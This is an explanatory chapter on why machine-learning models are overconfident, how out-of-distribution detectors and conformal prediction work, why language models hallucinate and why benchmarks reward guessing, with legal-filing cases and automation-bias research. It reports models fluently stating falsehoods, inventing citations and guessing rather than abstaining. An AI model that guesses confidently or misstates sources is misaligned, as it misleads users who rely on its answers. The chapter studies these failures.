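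Temperature scaling is a common way to correct overconfidence. It divides every score by a number T before softmax, and developers choose T using labelled examples kept out of training. With T = 2, the road-sign classifier's scores of 4, 2 and 0 become 2, 1 and 0, and its confidence in "stop" falls from 86.7% to 66.5%. But the chosen T suits only inputs similar to those labelled examples.

Many networks follow one linear formula within each region of possible inputs. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that almost any such network becomes extremely confident about inputs far enough from its training data. Suppose someone multiplies every value of an input x by a growing number α. The network has a finite number of regions, so αx eventually enters one that it never leaves. There, the score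 for category i is

zᵢ = α(vᵢ · x) + aᵢ

where vᵢ and aᵢ are fixed. The gaps between scores therefore keep growing with α. Scores of 2 and 1 give the leading category a probability of 73%. If the constants are small, an input ten times as far out has scores of about 20 and 10, which give 99.995%, although it looks no more like that category. Temperature scaling with T = 10 would restore the 73%, but moving the input ten times further out would cancel the correction.

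The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed maximum. Hein and colleagues still found that networks could be very confident about noise images, so they trained networks to spread their confidence evenly across the categories when shown such images. This also lowered confidence on some unrelated photographs, with little change in accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra category that dominates the others far from the training data. This guarantees low confidence in the original categories for very distant inputs, but not for an unfamiliar road sign that looks much like a familiar one.

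### Four kinds of detector

An out-of-distribution detector gives each input a score s(x), with higher scores for inputs that seem more familiar. It raises an alarm if the score is below a threshold. The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the model's confidence in its answer:

s(x) = max(p₁, …, p_K)

MSP often works on benchmarks because classifiers tend to be less confident about unfamiliar images. But softmax uses only the differences between scores. Scores of 4, 2 and 0 give the same confidence as 2, 0 and −2, although every score in the second set is lower. The energy score keeps this information:

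s(x) = log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The energy score is 4.14 for the first set of scores and 2.14 for the second. This difference helps identify unfamiliar inputs if familiar ones tend to get higher scores overall. It wouldn't solve the problem that Hein and colleagues describe, because the energy score also rises as the largest score grows.

Other detectors use the features, which are the values a network computes just before its final scores. The Mahalanobis method records the average features μ_c of each category c, and a matrix Σ that describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. An input's score is

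s(x) = −min over c of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

where h(x) is the input's features. This is the squared distance to the nearest category, with a minus sign, measured relative to normal variation. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a difference of 5 adds 25 to the squared distance in the first feature but only 0.25 in the second.

A density model learns, without needing categories, a function p(x) that should be high where training data is common, and the detector flags inputs for which p(x) is low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that such a model can assign a higher likelihood to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones. They trained a density model called Glow on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on photographs of house numbers. New CIFAR-10 photographs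 averaged 3.464 bits per pixel value and house numbers averaged 2.389, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

Each image has 3,072 values, so the average difference is about 3,300 bits. The model therefore assigned a typical house number about 2³³⁰⁰ times the likelihood of a typical photograph of the kind it was trained on. Two other types of density model also assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers. A model trained on house numbers, however, did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 photographs.

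One reason this can happen is that the most likely inputs need not be typical. If an image's values come from a standard bell curve, the most likely image is all zeros, but typical images are far from it. Nalisnick and colleagues found that, for a restricted version of their model, the averages and variances of the two collections helped explain the difference.

### How many alarms are real

Researchers usually report two measures, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC is the same measure as the AUC in the sepsis studies. Here it is the chance that a familiar input gets a higher score than an unfamiliar one, with ties counting as half. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector misses when its threshold lets through 95% of familiar ones. FPR stands for "false positive rate", where "positive" means familiar. A lower FPR95 is better, and guessing gives 95%.

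Neither measure depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, but an operator's workload does. Suppose a system receives a million inputs a day, of which 100 are unfamiliar, and its detector has an FPR95 of 20%. The detector raises 80 correct alarms and 49,995 false ones, so only about one alarm in 626 is correct. If half of the inputs were unfamiliar, 94% of the alarms would be correct.

To get down to ten alarms for each real one, the detector would have to let through about 99.93% of familiar inputs and still catch 80 of the 100 unfamiliar ones. FPR95 doesn't show whether it can do this. Lowering the threshold to avoid false alarms makes the detector miss more unfamiliar inputs, so the right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

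### Near and far cases

OpenOOD, a standard set of tests, divides unfamiliar images into near and far cases. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) lists examples for a model trained on CIFAR-10: CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs in other categories, is a near case, while handwritten digits and textures are far cases. OpenOOD version 1.5 added datasets and test settings, according to *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç et al., 2026).

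A detector can miss far more unfamiliar images when they resemble the familiar data. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, a detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) missed 37.3% of CIFAR-100 images at the FPR95 threshold, but almost no handwritten digits. With ImageNet as the familiar data, it missed 60.9% of images in NINCO, a set that resembles ImageNet, and 18.2% of textures.

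Even harder cases come from mistakes in ImageNet itself. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collected 655 images that ImageNet labels as one of its 1,000 categories but that show something else. One, labelled "electric ray", shows a fish called a Denison barb. The researchers tested 21 detectors on a strong classifier called EVA02-L. The table gives the best result for each set of images.

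| Unfamiliar images | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 1.2% | 99.8% |
| NINCO | 16.9% | 96.7% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% | 96.2% |
| Species | 40.2% | 88.4% |
| IN1k-OOD | 48.2% | 83.3% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | 84.2% |

These results are somewhat optimistic, because an operator wouldn't know in advance which of the 21 detectors would do best. On the other hand, some older sets contain images that belong to an ImageNet category, which makes detectors look worse than they are. Fi-ImageNet-1k is an unusually hard sample, since human labellers had already mistaken its images for familiar categories. AUROC is slightly better on Fi-ImageNet-1k than on IN1k-OOD, but FPR95 is much worse, so a detector that ranks images equally well overall may still miss many more unfamiliar ones at the threshold an operator uses.

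Which detector works best depends on how the classifier was trained. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 differently trained versions of the same network and found that none was best for every version. Detection improved as the classifier's accuracy rose to 76.19%, the level of the standard version, and declined slightly above that.

Their results also show that MSP is poor at distinguishing unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the classifier got wrong. Its AUROC was 90.7% when the classifier had got the familiar images right, but 67.7% when it had got them wrong. GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers of the network, scored 89.7% in both cases. But GRAM was no better than guessing at telling correct answers from mistakes on familiar images, while MSP's AUROC on that task was 84.8%. An operator who wants to catch both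 unfamiliar inputs and ordinary mistakes may therefore need two detectors.

Good results on photographs may not carry over to other kinds of data. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) says that researchers developed and tuned most detectors on natural images. The paper also tests detectors on OpenMIBOOD, a benchmark of medical images. *MOOD* (2026) tests detectors on models that predict the properties of materials. Among detectors that had no unfamiliar examples to learn from, the best averaged an AUROC of 0.531, barely better than guessing.

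### When detection is impossible

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that more training data can't, in general, lead to the best possible detector, because the training data contains no unfamiliar inputs. Suppose familiar sensor readings spread evenly from 0 to 10. The best detector flags readings near 7 if unfamiliar readings cluster tightly there, but readings near 3 if they cluster there instead. The training data is the same in both cases, so no detector learned from it can be the best in both.

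In this example, familiar and unfamiliar readings overlap. Fang and colleagues also proved that detection can be impossible even without overlap. They found that, when there is no overlap, detectors built from ordinary fully connected networks can learn the task only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that the result is of little practical help. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the work, concludes that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

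Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection becomes learnable if every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. A detector can then accept every input within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it accepts more of the familiar ones as it collects examples. But no fixed number of examples is enough for every distribution unless the familiar data also has a limited spread. Even then, covering the space of possible photographs could take an enormous number of examples. The proof therefore helps explain why unfamiliar inputs are easier to detect when they are far from the familiar data, but it offers little help with those nearby.

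### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that better formulas won't fix detectors based on ordinary classifiers, because these detectors don't measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. MSP measures whether the model is unsure which category to choose, and the Mahalanobis method measures whether an input's features are unusual.

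In one experiment, a network learned to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and was then shown dogs. It had no reason to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, so its features for the two animals overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis method detected the dogs as unfamiliar with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Detectors also often mistake familiar images for unfamiliar ones, because a familiar image can be ambiguous. Confidence-based detectors had an AUROC of only about 0.6 when separating ImageNet photographs that fit several categories from unfamiliar images.

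Li and colleagues also examined several proposed remedies:

- An ensemble uses disagreement between several trained models as a sign of unfamiliarity. With enough familiar data, the models may agree even on inputs unlike anything in it.
- Outlier exposure trains a model to be unsure about a collection of unfamiliar images. It improved detection on most of the benchmarks they tried, but reduced accuracy by over 10% on altered versions of familiar images, which the model should still have recognised.
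- An "anything else" category works if its training examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs that arrive later. With cups and skyscrapers as examples, a model that distinguished keyboards from porcupines could flag bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.
- Larger models learn more features that separate familiar from unfamiliar images, but even the largest one they tested had features that left over 5% error in a hard near case.

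Density models don't solve the problem either, because the chance that an input is unfamiliar depends on the ratio p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x), and they learn only p(x) from training. If familiar values centre on 0 and unfamiliar ones on 2, a value of −3 is almost certainly familiar, but even a perfect model of the familiar data would flag it because it is rare.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose unfamiliar set included a category from the training data. Removing that category raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911, so some poor results reflect bad tests. The paper presents this finding as an addition to Li and colleagues' argument, not a rebuttal.

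Rozumnyi and colleagues' results suggest that some newer models already have the features needed to detect unfamiliar inputs. They tested eight models that match images to written labels, and added labels for things outside ImageNet. They counted an image as unfamiliar if too much of its similarity was to the outside labels. The average FPR95 was 77.8% without outside labels, 58.6% with about 19,600 suggested by a language model, and 13.8% with the correct labels for the test images. The best model reached 6.0%. The features could therefore separate most of these images, but the detector needed labels that matched the unfamiliar ones.

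Li and colleagues are right that ordinary training doesn't guarantee detection. A detector can still be useful where unfamiliar inputs usually look strange, as blank scans and images from a broken camera do. They also point out that detection isn't always the right goal. A hospital would usually prefer an X-ray model that works on images from a new machine to one that flags them all.

### Conformal prediction

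Instead of trying to recognise unfamiliar inputs, a model can give a set of possible answers that is larger when it is less certain. Conformal prediction does this for any model and guarantees how often the set contains the right answer. For a classifier and a target of 90%, a simple version works as follows:

1. Collect 999 labelled examples that played no part in training.
2. For each, calculate an error score, such as 1 minus the model's probability for the correct label.
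3. Sort the error scores and find the 900th smallest, q.
4. For a new input, include every label whose error score would be at most q.

If q is 0.7, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 30%. A photograph with 87% for "stop" and 12% for "speed limit" gets only "stop", while one with 62% and 37% gets both. In general, with n labelled examples and a permitted error rate α, q is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest error score, and

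P(the set contains the right label) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the labelled examples and the new input are equally likely to arrive in any order. The new input's error score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 900 smallest. The guarantee holds even if the model is badly calibrated or inaccurate, although an inaccurate model will produce large sets.

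Distribution shift breaks exchangeability. Suppose 10% of the road-sign photographs show snow, and the prediction sets contain the right label for 60% of snowy photographs and 93.3% of the others. Overall coverage is then the guaranteed 90%. If half of the photographs show snow in winter, coverage falls to about 77%. The guarantee applies only to the average over all photographs, so coverage of the snowy ones could be below 90% even before the shift.

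If the mix of inputs changes but nothing else does, software can restore the guarantee by giving more weight to labelled examples that resemble the new inputs. This requires some examples of each kind of input and an estimate of how much more or less common each kind has become. Another version adjusts q as the correct answers arrive, so it can react only after errors have happened. Neither version can give a correct set for a photograph of a cow if all the labels are road signs.

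Conformal prediction can also set a detector's threshold so that the detector flags at most 5% of familiar inputs on average. This controls false alarms but does not limit how many unfamiliar inputs the detector misses.

### Do language models know what they don't know?

The detectors above can also be used on language models that sort text into categories. Li and colleagues tested BART, a model they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At the FPR95 threshold, its uncertainty scores missed over 95% of examples from one unfamiliar collection and over 92% from another, about as bad as guessing. However, the first collection has the same task and the same three possible answers, so BART may have been able to answer many of its questions correctly even though the source was unfamiliar.

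It's harder to say what is unfamiliar to a general chatbot, because its training data covers much of the internet and is usually secret. So researchers more often test whether its confidence matches its accuracy. To measure confidence, they can use the probabilities it assigns to its tokens, ask it for a percentage, or ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's confidence closely matched its accuracy on a multiple-choice test after its initial training, but matched less closely after the further training that made it a chatbot.

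Results from 2025 showed that models were seriously overconfident on hard questions. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, asked models to state their confidence in each answer. The models in the original paper got fewer than 15% of the questions right, and all had calibration errors above 70%. Later models answer many more correctly, which narrows the gap even if their confidence stays the same, but a model that is 90% confident and right half the time is still overconfident by 40 points.

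AbstentionBench, also from 2025, tested 20 language models on questions they shouldn't answer directly, such as those with false premises or missing information. Larger models did little better than smaller ones, and extra training in reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining on average. Scoring rules that reward guessing may be part of the cause. The results show that a model can become better at solving problems without becoming better at recognising the ones it can't solve. They don't show how current models would do, and a question with missing information isn't necessarily unfamiliar.

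A single probability also doesn't show whether an outcome is random or the model just hasn't learned the answer. A model should give 50% for heads on a fair coin, and it might also give 50% for a yes-or-no fact missing from its training data. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) proposes separating these cases by training a model to predict two answers to the same question. An expert's first answer to a factual question helps the model predict the second unless it has already learned the fact, whereas one toss of a fair coin doesn't help it predict the next. The amount by which the first answer changes the second prediction therefore measures what the model hasn't learned. The method needs training data with two independent answers to each question, which ordinary text seldom provides.

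## Why do generative models state false things fluently?

A language model learns to produce text that resembles its training data, and a false sentence can resemble that data as closely as a true one. Grammatical patterns recur millions of times in the data, while many facts appear once or not at all. A hallucination is output that is fluent and plausible but false, or unsupported by the source it is supposedly based on. Later training reduces hallucinations, but most tests of language models still reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

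### Kinds of hallucination

The simplest kind of error is a wrong factual answer. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

A model can also misreport a text it was given, for example by adding a claim to a summary. The claim may be true, but the text doesn't support it. Voronoi, a site for data graphics, cites tests by the European Broadcasting Union in which AI assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of cases.

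Invented citations are correctly formatted but refer to works that don't exist. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher at HEC Paris, says in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that legal citations always have the same format, so a model can easily fill in the template with a fake.

When writing code, a model may call a function or install a package that doesn't exist. The program usually fails when run, so this error is easier to notice than a wrong date. An invented package name becomes dangerous if an attacker publishes malicious code under it.

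### Why learning from text leads to errors

Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech begin with the base model, the version before any training on example answers or human ratings. They show that it will make errors even if all the text it learned from is true. Their proof compares writing statements with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

Imagine a test in which half of the statements are valid ones drawn from the same distribution as the training data, and half are errors picked at random from a set E of plausible falsehoods. Any base model can take this test. A statement counts as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues proved that

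err ≥ 2 × err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the share of the model's own output that is false, err_judge is the share of the test it gets wrong, |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures poor calibration.

Suppose the model accepts a share a of the false statements and rejects a share r of the valid ones. Its error rate on the test is then (a + r)/2. Each false statement it accepts has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates these statements at a total rate of at least a. The valid statements it rejects make up a share r of real text, but the model gives them very little probability. If it is well calibrated, most of the missing probability must be on other false statements. The model therefore generates false statements at a rate of at least about a + r, twice its error rate on the test.

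A question about a birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is 0.5%. A model that misjudges 10% of the test must give wrong birthdays at least 19.5% of the time, minus δ. Training on text tends to make δ small, because if the model gave the accepted statements too much or too little probability overall, rescaling those probabilities would lower its loss.

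Judging whether a statement is true is hardest when no pattern connects a question to its answer, as with birthdays. Suppose a fifth of the birthday statements in the training data are about people whose birthday appears only once. Then about 20% of new birthday statements would be about someone the data doesn't cover, according to an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. A calibrated base model imitates this mix, so about 20% of the birthdays it states are guesses, and almost all of those are wrong. The facts seen once indicate how many other facts are missing, but they aren't necessarily the ones the model gets wrong.

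The exact theorem also subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. In the birthday case, the guaranteed minimum is 7.7% for a million examples and 18.0% for 100 million, again minus δ. Kalai and colleagues also proved that a calibrated model can come close to the 20%, so the result isn't far from the best possible.

Some errors have other causes. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". It processes the word as tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE", which hide the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, spelled out the word and correctly answered 1. Models also repeat falsehoods from their training data.

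### Tests that reward guessing

Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure, but this often fails. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests developers use to compare models. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model scores better on average by guessing than by abstaining.

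*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question, and more than three quarters of its answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower than o4-mini's.

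Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in each question and charge t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and an abstention none. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a target of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should withhold it. (The 2025 paper lists the penalty for 75% as 2, which is a slip.)

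| Confidence target | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at a 60% chance of being right | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary accuracy) | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that some school exams use. Kalai and colleagues propose adding the penalty to the question itself and using this scoring in the main benchmarks. The same model can then guess in a quiz but decline to answer a medical question. They argue that separate hallucination tests have little influence while the best-known leaderboards still reward guessing.

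### Objections to this account

The proof covers base models, but most people use models that have had further training. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it used only a list of stored answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. The 20% in the birthday example therefore doesn't predict a chatbot's hallucination rate.

What counts as an error also matters. *Innovation* (2026) notes that an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala has no standard of truth beyond the source of the training documents. Under it, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it states something absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. The 2025 paper partly avoids this by defining hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. But it treats a biography with one wrong date and a biography that is false throughout as equal errors,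 so its error counts are a poor guide to how much harm the errors do.

Birthdays also suit the theory unusually well because nothing else about a person predicts them. Many other facts are partly predictable. For example, a model that has never read where a Portuguese novelist went to school is still more likely than chance to name the right country.

The explanation based on test scores has weaker support than the proof. Accuracy scores clearly reward guessing, but developers also train models on human ratings, and users may prefer a chatbot that always has an answer. Stronger evidence would come from training two copies of a model, one guided by accuracy and the other by scores that penalise wrong answers, and comparing how often each hallucinates.

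Penalties also can't help when a model is confidently wrong. If it is 95% confident in answers that are right 60% of the time, it will still answer when the confidence target is 75%, and lose an average of 0.6 points per question. Changing the scoring gives developers a reason to improve a model's confidence estimates, but doesn't provide a method for doing so.

### Accuracy and errors in 2026

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, separates wrong answers from abstentions. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which corresponds to the penalty of 1 in the table above. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of 40 models scored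 above zero at the launch in November 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro led with 13.

Models have improved a lot since then. In early November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so models have probably improved more since launch than the scores show.

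Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score of 46 means it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. The rest are partial answers and abstentions. Fable 5.1's rate can be calculated as about 69%. Carbon's reported rate was 11%, which together with its net score implies that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong.

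| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score | Score if a wrong answer cost 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 | 45 |

Fable 5.1 is better if someone will check every answer, because it gives more right answers. Carbon is much better if a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good. The last column assumes that neither model would change its behaviour if the question stated the higher penalty.

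Of Fable 5.1's answers that were fully right or wrong, about 24% were wrong, so its hallucination rate of 69% doesn't mean that most of its answers were false. A low rate also doesn't guarantee a useful model. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, but its net score was outside the top three, so it can't have answered more than about half of the questions correctly.

A newer model may give both more correct answers and more wrong ones. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that, on the earlier version of the test, accuracy rose from 65.4% for Fable 5 to 67.2% for Fable 5.1, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Wrong answers therefore increased from about 22.0% of all questions to 23.8%. The net score stayed the same, although a leaderboard based on accuracy would have shown an improvement.

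### Looking the answer up

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection for passages related to the question and adds them to the model's input, and the model bases its answer on them. This helps most with rare facts, because the model no longer needs to have learned them in training.

The search may still miss the right passage or return an outdated one, and the model may misstate what the search returns. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that use retrieval. Current tools may do better. Kalai and colleagues add that, when a search finds nothing useful, ordinary accuracy scoring still rewards a guess. Retrieval also doesn't prevent mistakes in counting or arithmetic.

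Checking an answer is a separate step from generating it. For a legal citation, software can look up whether the case exists and search the decision for the quoted words. A person then judges whether the decision supports the argument. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for such checks from the Free Law Project, a non-profit.

These checks catch different errors. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 errors in court filings. Of these, 53% were citations of cases that don't exist, 20% were false quotations and 26% were wrong descriptions of real cases. Looking up the case names would catch about half of the errors. Searching for the quotations as well would raise this to about three quarters, and someone would have to read the decisions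 to find the rest.

Asking a model to correct its own draft is a much weaker check. The Straits Times describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk found invented quotations in a draft written with Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to fix them and filed the result without reviewing it. In May 2026, the judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations and fined the lawyer $1,000.

### Asking more than once

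Software can also look for signs of guessing without any outside source. A model that has learned a fact usually gives the same answer each time, while a model that is guessing may give a different one, as DeepSeek-V3 did with the birthday. Semantic entropy, a method that Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, measures this disagreement:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens.
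2. Group the answers by meaning, so that "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" count as the same answer.
3. Find the share p of answers in each group and compute H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …).
4. Withhold the answer, or send it to a person, if H is above a chosen threshold.

If ten answers all mean the same thing, H is 0. If eight agree and the other two give one alternative, H is 0.50, and if all ten split evenly between five meanings, H is 1.61. The answers are grouped by meaning because a model can phrase one fact in many ways, and comparing only the wording would count those differences as uncertainty.

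In a 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested a simpler version on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered SimpleQA's 4,326 questions twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the software kept the first answer; otherwise it abstained. This reduced errors for all four models but also reduced accuracy.

Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and a different wrong answer whenever it errs. Two independent answers are both right 36% of the time and otherwise disagree. The check withholds answers that disagree, which removes all the errors but also many right answers, so accuracy falls from 60% to 36%. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, however, the average score rises from −0.6 to 0.36. If the model always makes the same mistake, both answers are wrong 16% of the time and the check accepts them, so the average score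 is −0.12.

When the researchers included the scoring rules for errors and abstentions in the questions, versions of the check improved every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, they used a version that picked the better of two answers and never abstained, so the gain in accuracy there came from a different procedure. Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to everything.

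Comparing repeated answers can't expose an error the model makes every time, such as repeating a common myth from its training data. Each extra answer also takes more computing time.

### Invented cases in court

Court filings provide some of the clearest evidence of harm from hallucinations, because an opponent or judge can check whether a cited case exists. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 injury claim against an airline, lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, when the court questioned the citations, the lawyers supplied copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the lawyers and their firm.

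Charlotin's public database lists court decisions that deal with AI hallucinations in legal filings. It grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 by mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put the total at 2,334 on 23 November 2026. These cases waste the time of courts and opponents. Legal Reader reports that recorded fines and other monetary sanctions have passed $1.15 million.

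New cases may be declining. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. At that pace, the fourth quarter would total about 200. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, which is consistent with the improvement on AA-Omniscience.

Part of the decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. If the quarterly figures cover the whole database, 944 of the 2,334 cases date from before 2026. But the database had only 690 cases in mid-December 2025, and the other 254 are unlikely to all date from the last two weeks of the year. He must have added many of them later, and may do the same for recent months.

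The database also misses many cases. The law blog post *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) explains that many hallucinations go unnoticed, judges don't mention every one they spot, and most decisions come from state trial courts that rarely publish them online. Charlotin's coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain.

Counts also depend on what a researcher includes. Charlotin generally requires a court to have found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones, and its British list reached 100 in October 2026. Charlotin's database had 59 British cases when The Straits Times reported on it some months earlier.

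None of these counts gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people write with AI. Charlotin doesn't consider the number of cases large. AI use is probably rising, at least among young lawyers. Hicks cites a 2026 survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working temporarily at firms) used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. People who represent themselves account for 60% of the US cases in LawDistrict's analysis. If their use is rising too, a steady number of cases would mean that errors per AI-assisted filing had fallen.

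## Why do people accept outputs they should reject?

Checking an output takes effort, and if a system is usually right, most of that effort seems wasted. People, including experts, therefore check less carefully or stop checking, and miss wrong outputs. In experiments, people working with an AI system do better on average than people working alone, but worse than either the person or the system alone, whichever is better.

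### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own judgement. Automation complacency is failing to monitor a machine closely enough because it seems reliable. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, links complacency to multitasking, when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention.

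Both can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, as when a radiologist recalls a healthy woman because software marked a harmless spot on her mammogram. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, as when a radiologist misses a tumour that the software didn't mark.

Accepting an output without checking it can be sensible. Suppose an output is wrong with probability e, a check would catch the error with probability d, an uncaught error costs L and the check costs c. Checking pays only if

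e × d × L > c

If 2% of outputs are wrong, a check catches 80% of errors, and an uncaught error wastes an hour, then checking an output saves about 58 seconds on average and is worthwhile only if it takes less time than that. But people who consider only their own time will check too little when an error harms someone else, such as a patient.

### Measuring reliance

Overreliance is the share of a system's wrong outputs that a person accepts, and underreliance is the share of its right outputs that the person rejects. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time, and its user accepts 95% of its right answers and corrects 30% of its wrong ones. Overreliance is then 70% and underreliance is 5%. Out of 1,000 answers, the user corrects 30 wrong ones but replaces 45 right ones with mistakes. The final answers are therefore right 88.5% of the time, compared with 90% for the system alone.

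For a system with accuracy a, overreliance o and underreliance u, the pair's accuracy is

a(1 − u) + (1 − a)(1 − o)

This assumes that when the user rejects an answer, the replacement is right if the system was wrong and wrong if the system was right. The user in the example would raise accuracy from 80% to 82% with a weaker system, but lower it from 99% to about 94% with a stronger one. The more accurate the system, the fewer of its right answers a user can reject without lowering overall accuracy.

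Overreliance is hard to measure because a person who accepts a wrong output might have made the same mistake without the system. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of trainee radiologists, counts automation bias only when a trainee's answer matches the AI's wrong suggestion. This excludes unrelated mistakes, but only a comparison with unaided answers can show how many of the matching mistakes the AI caused.

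### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

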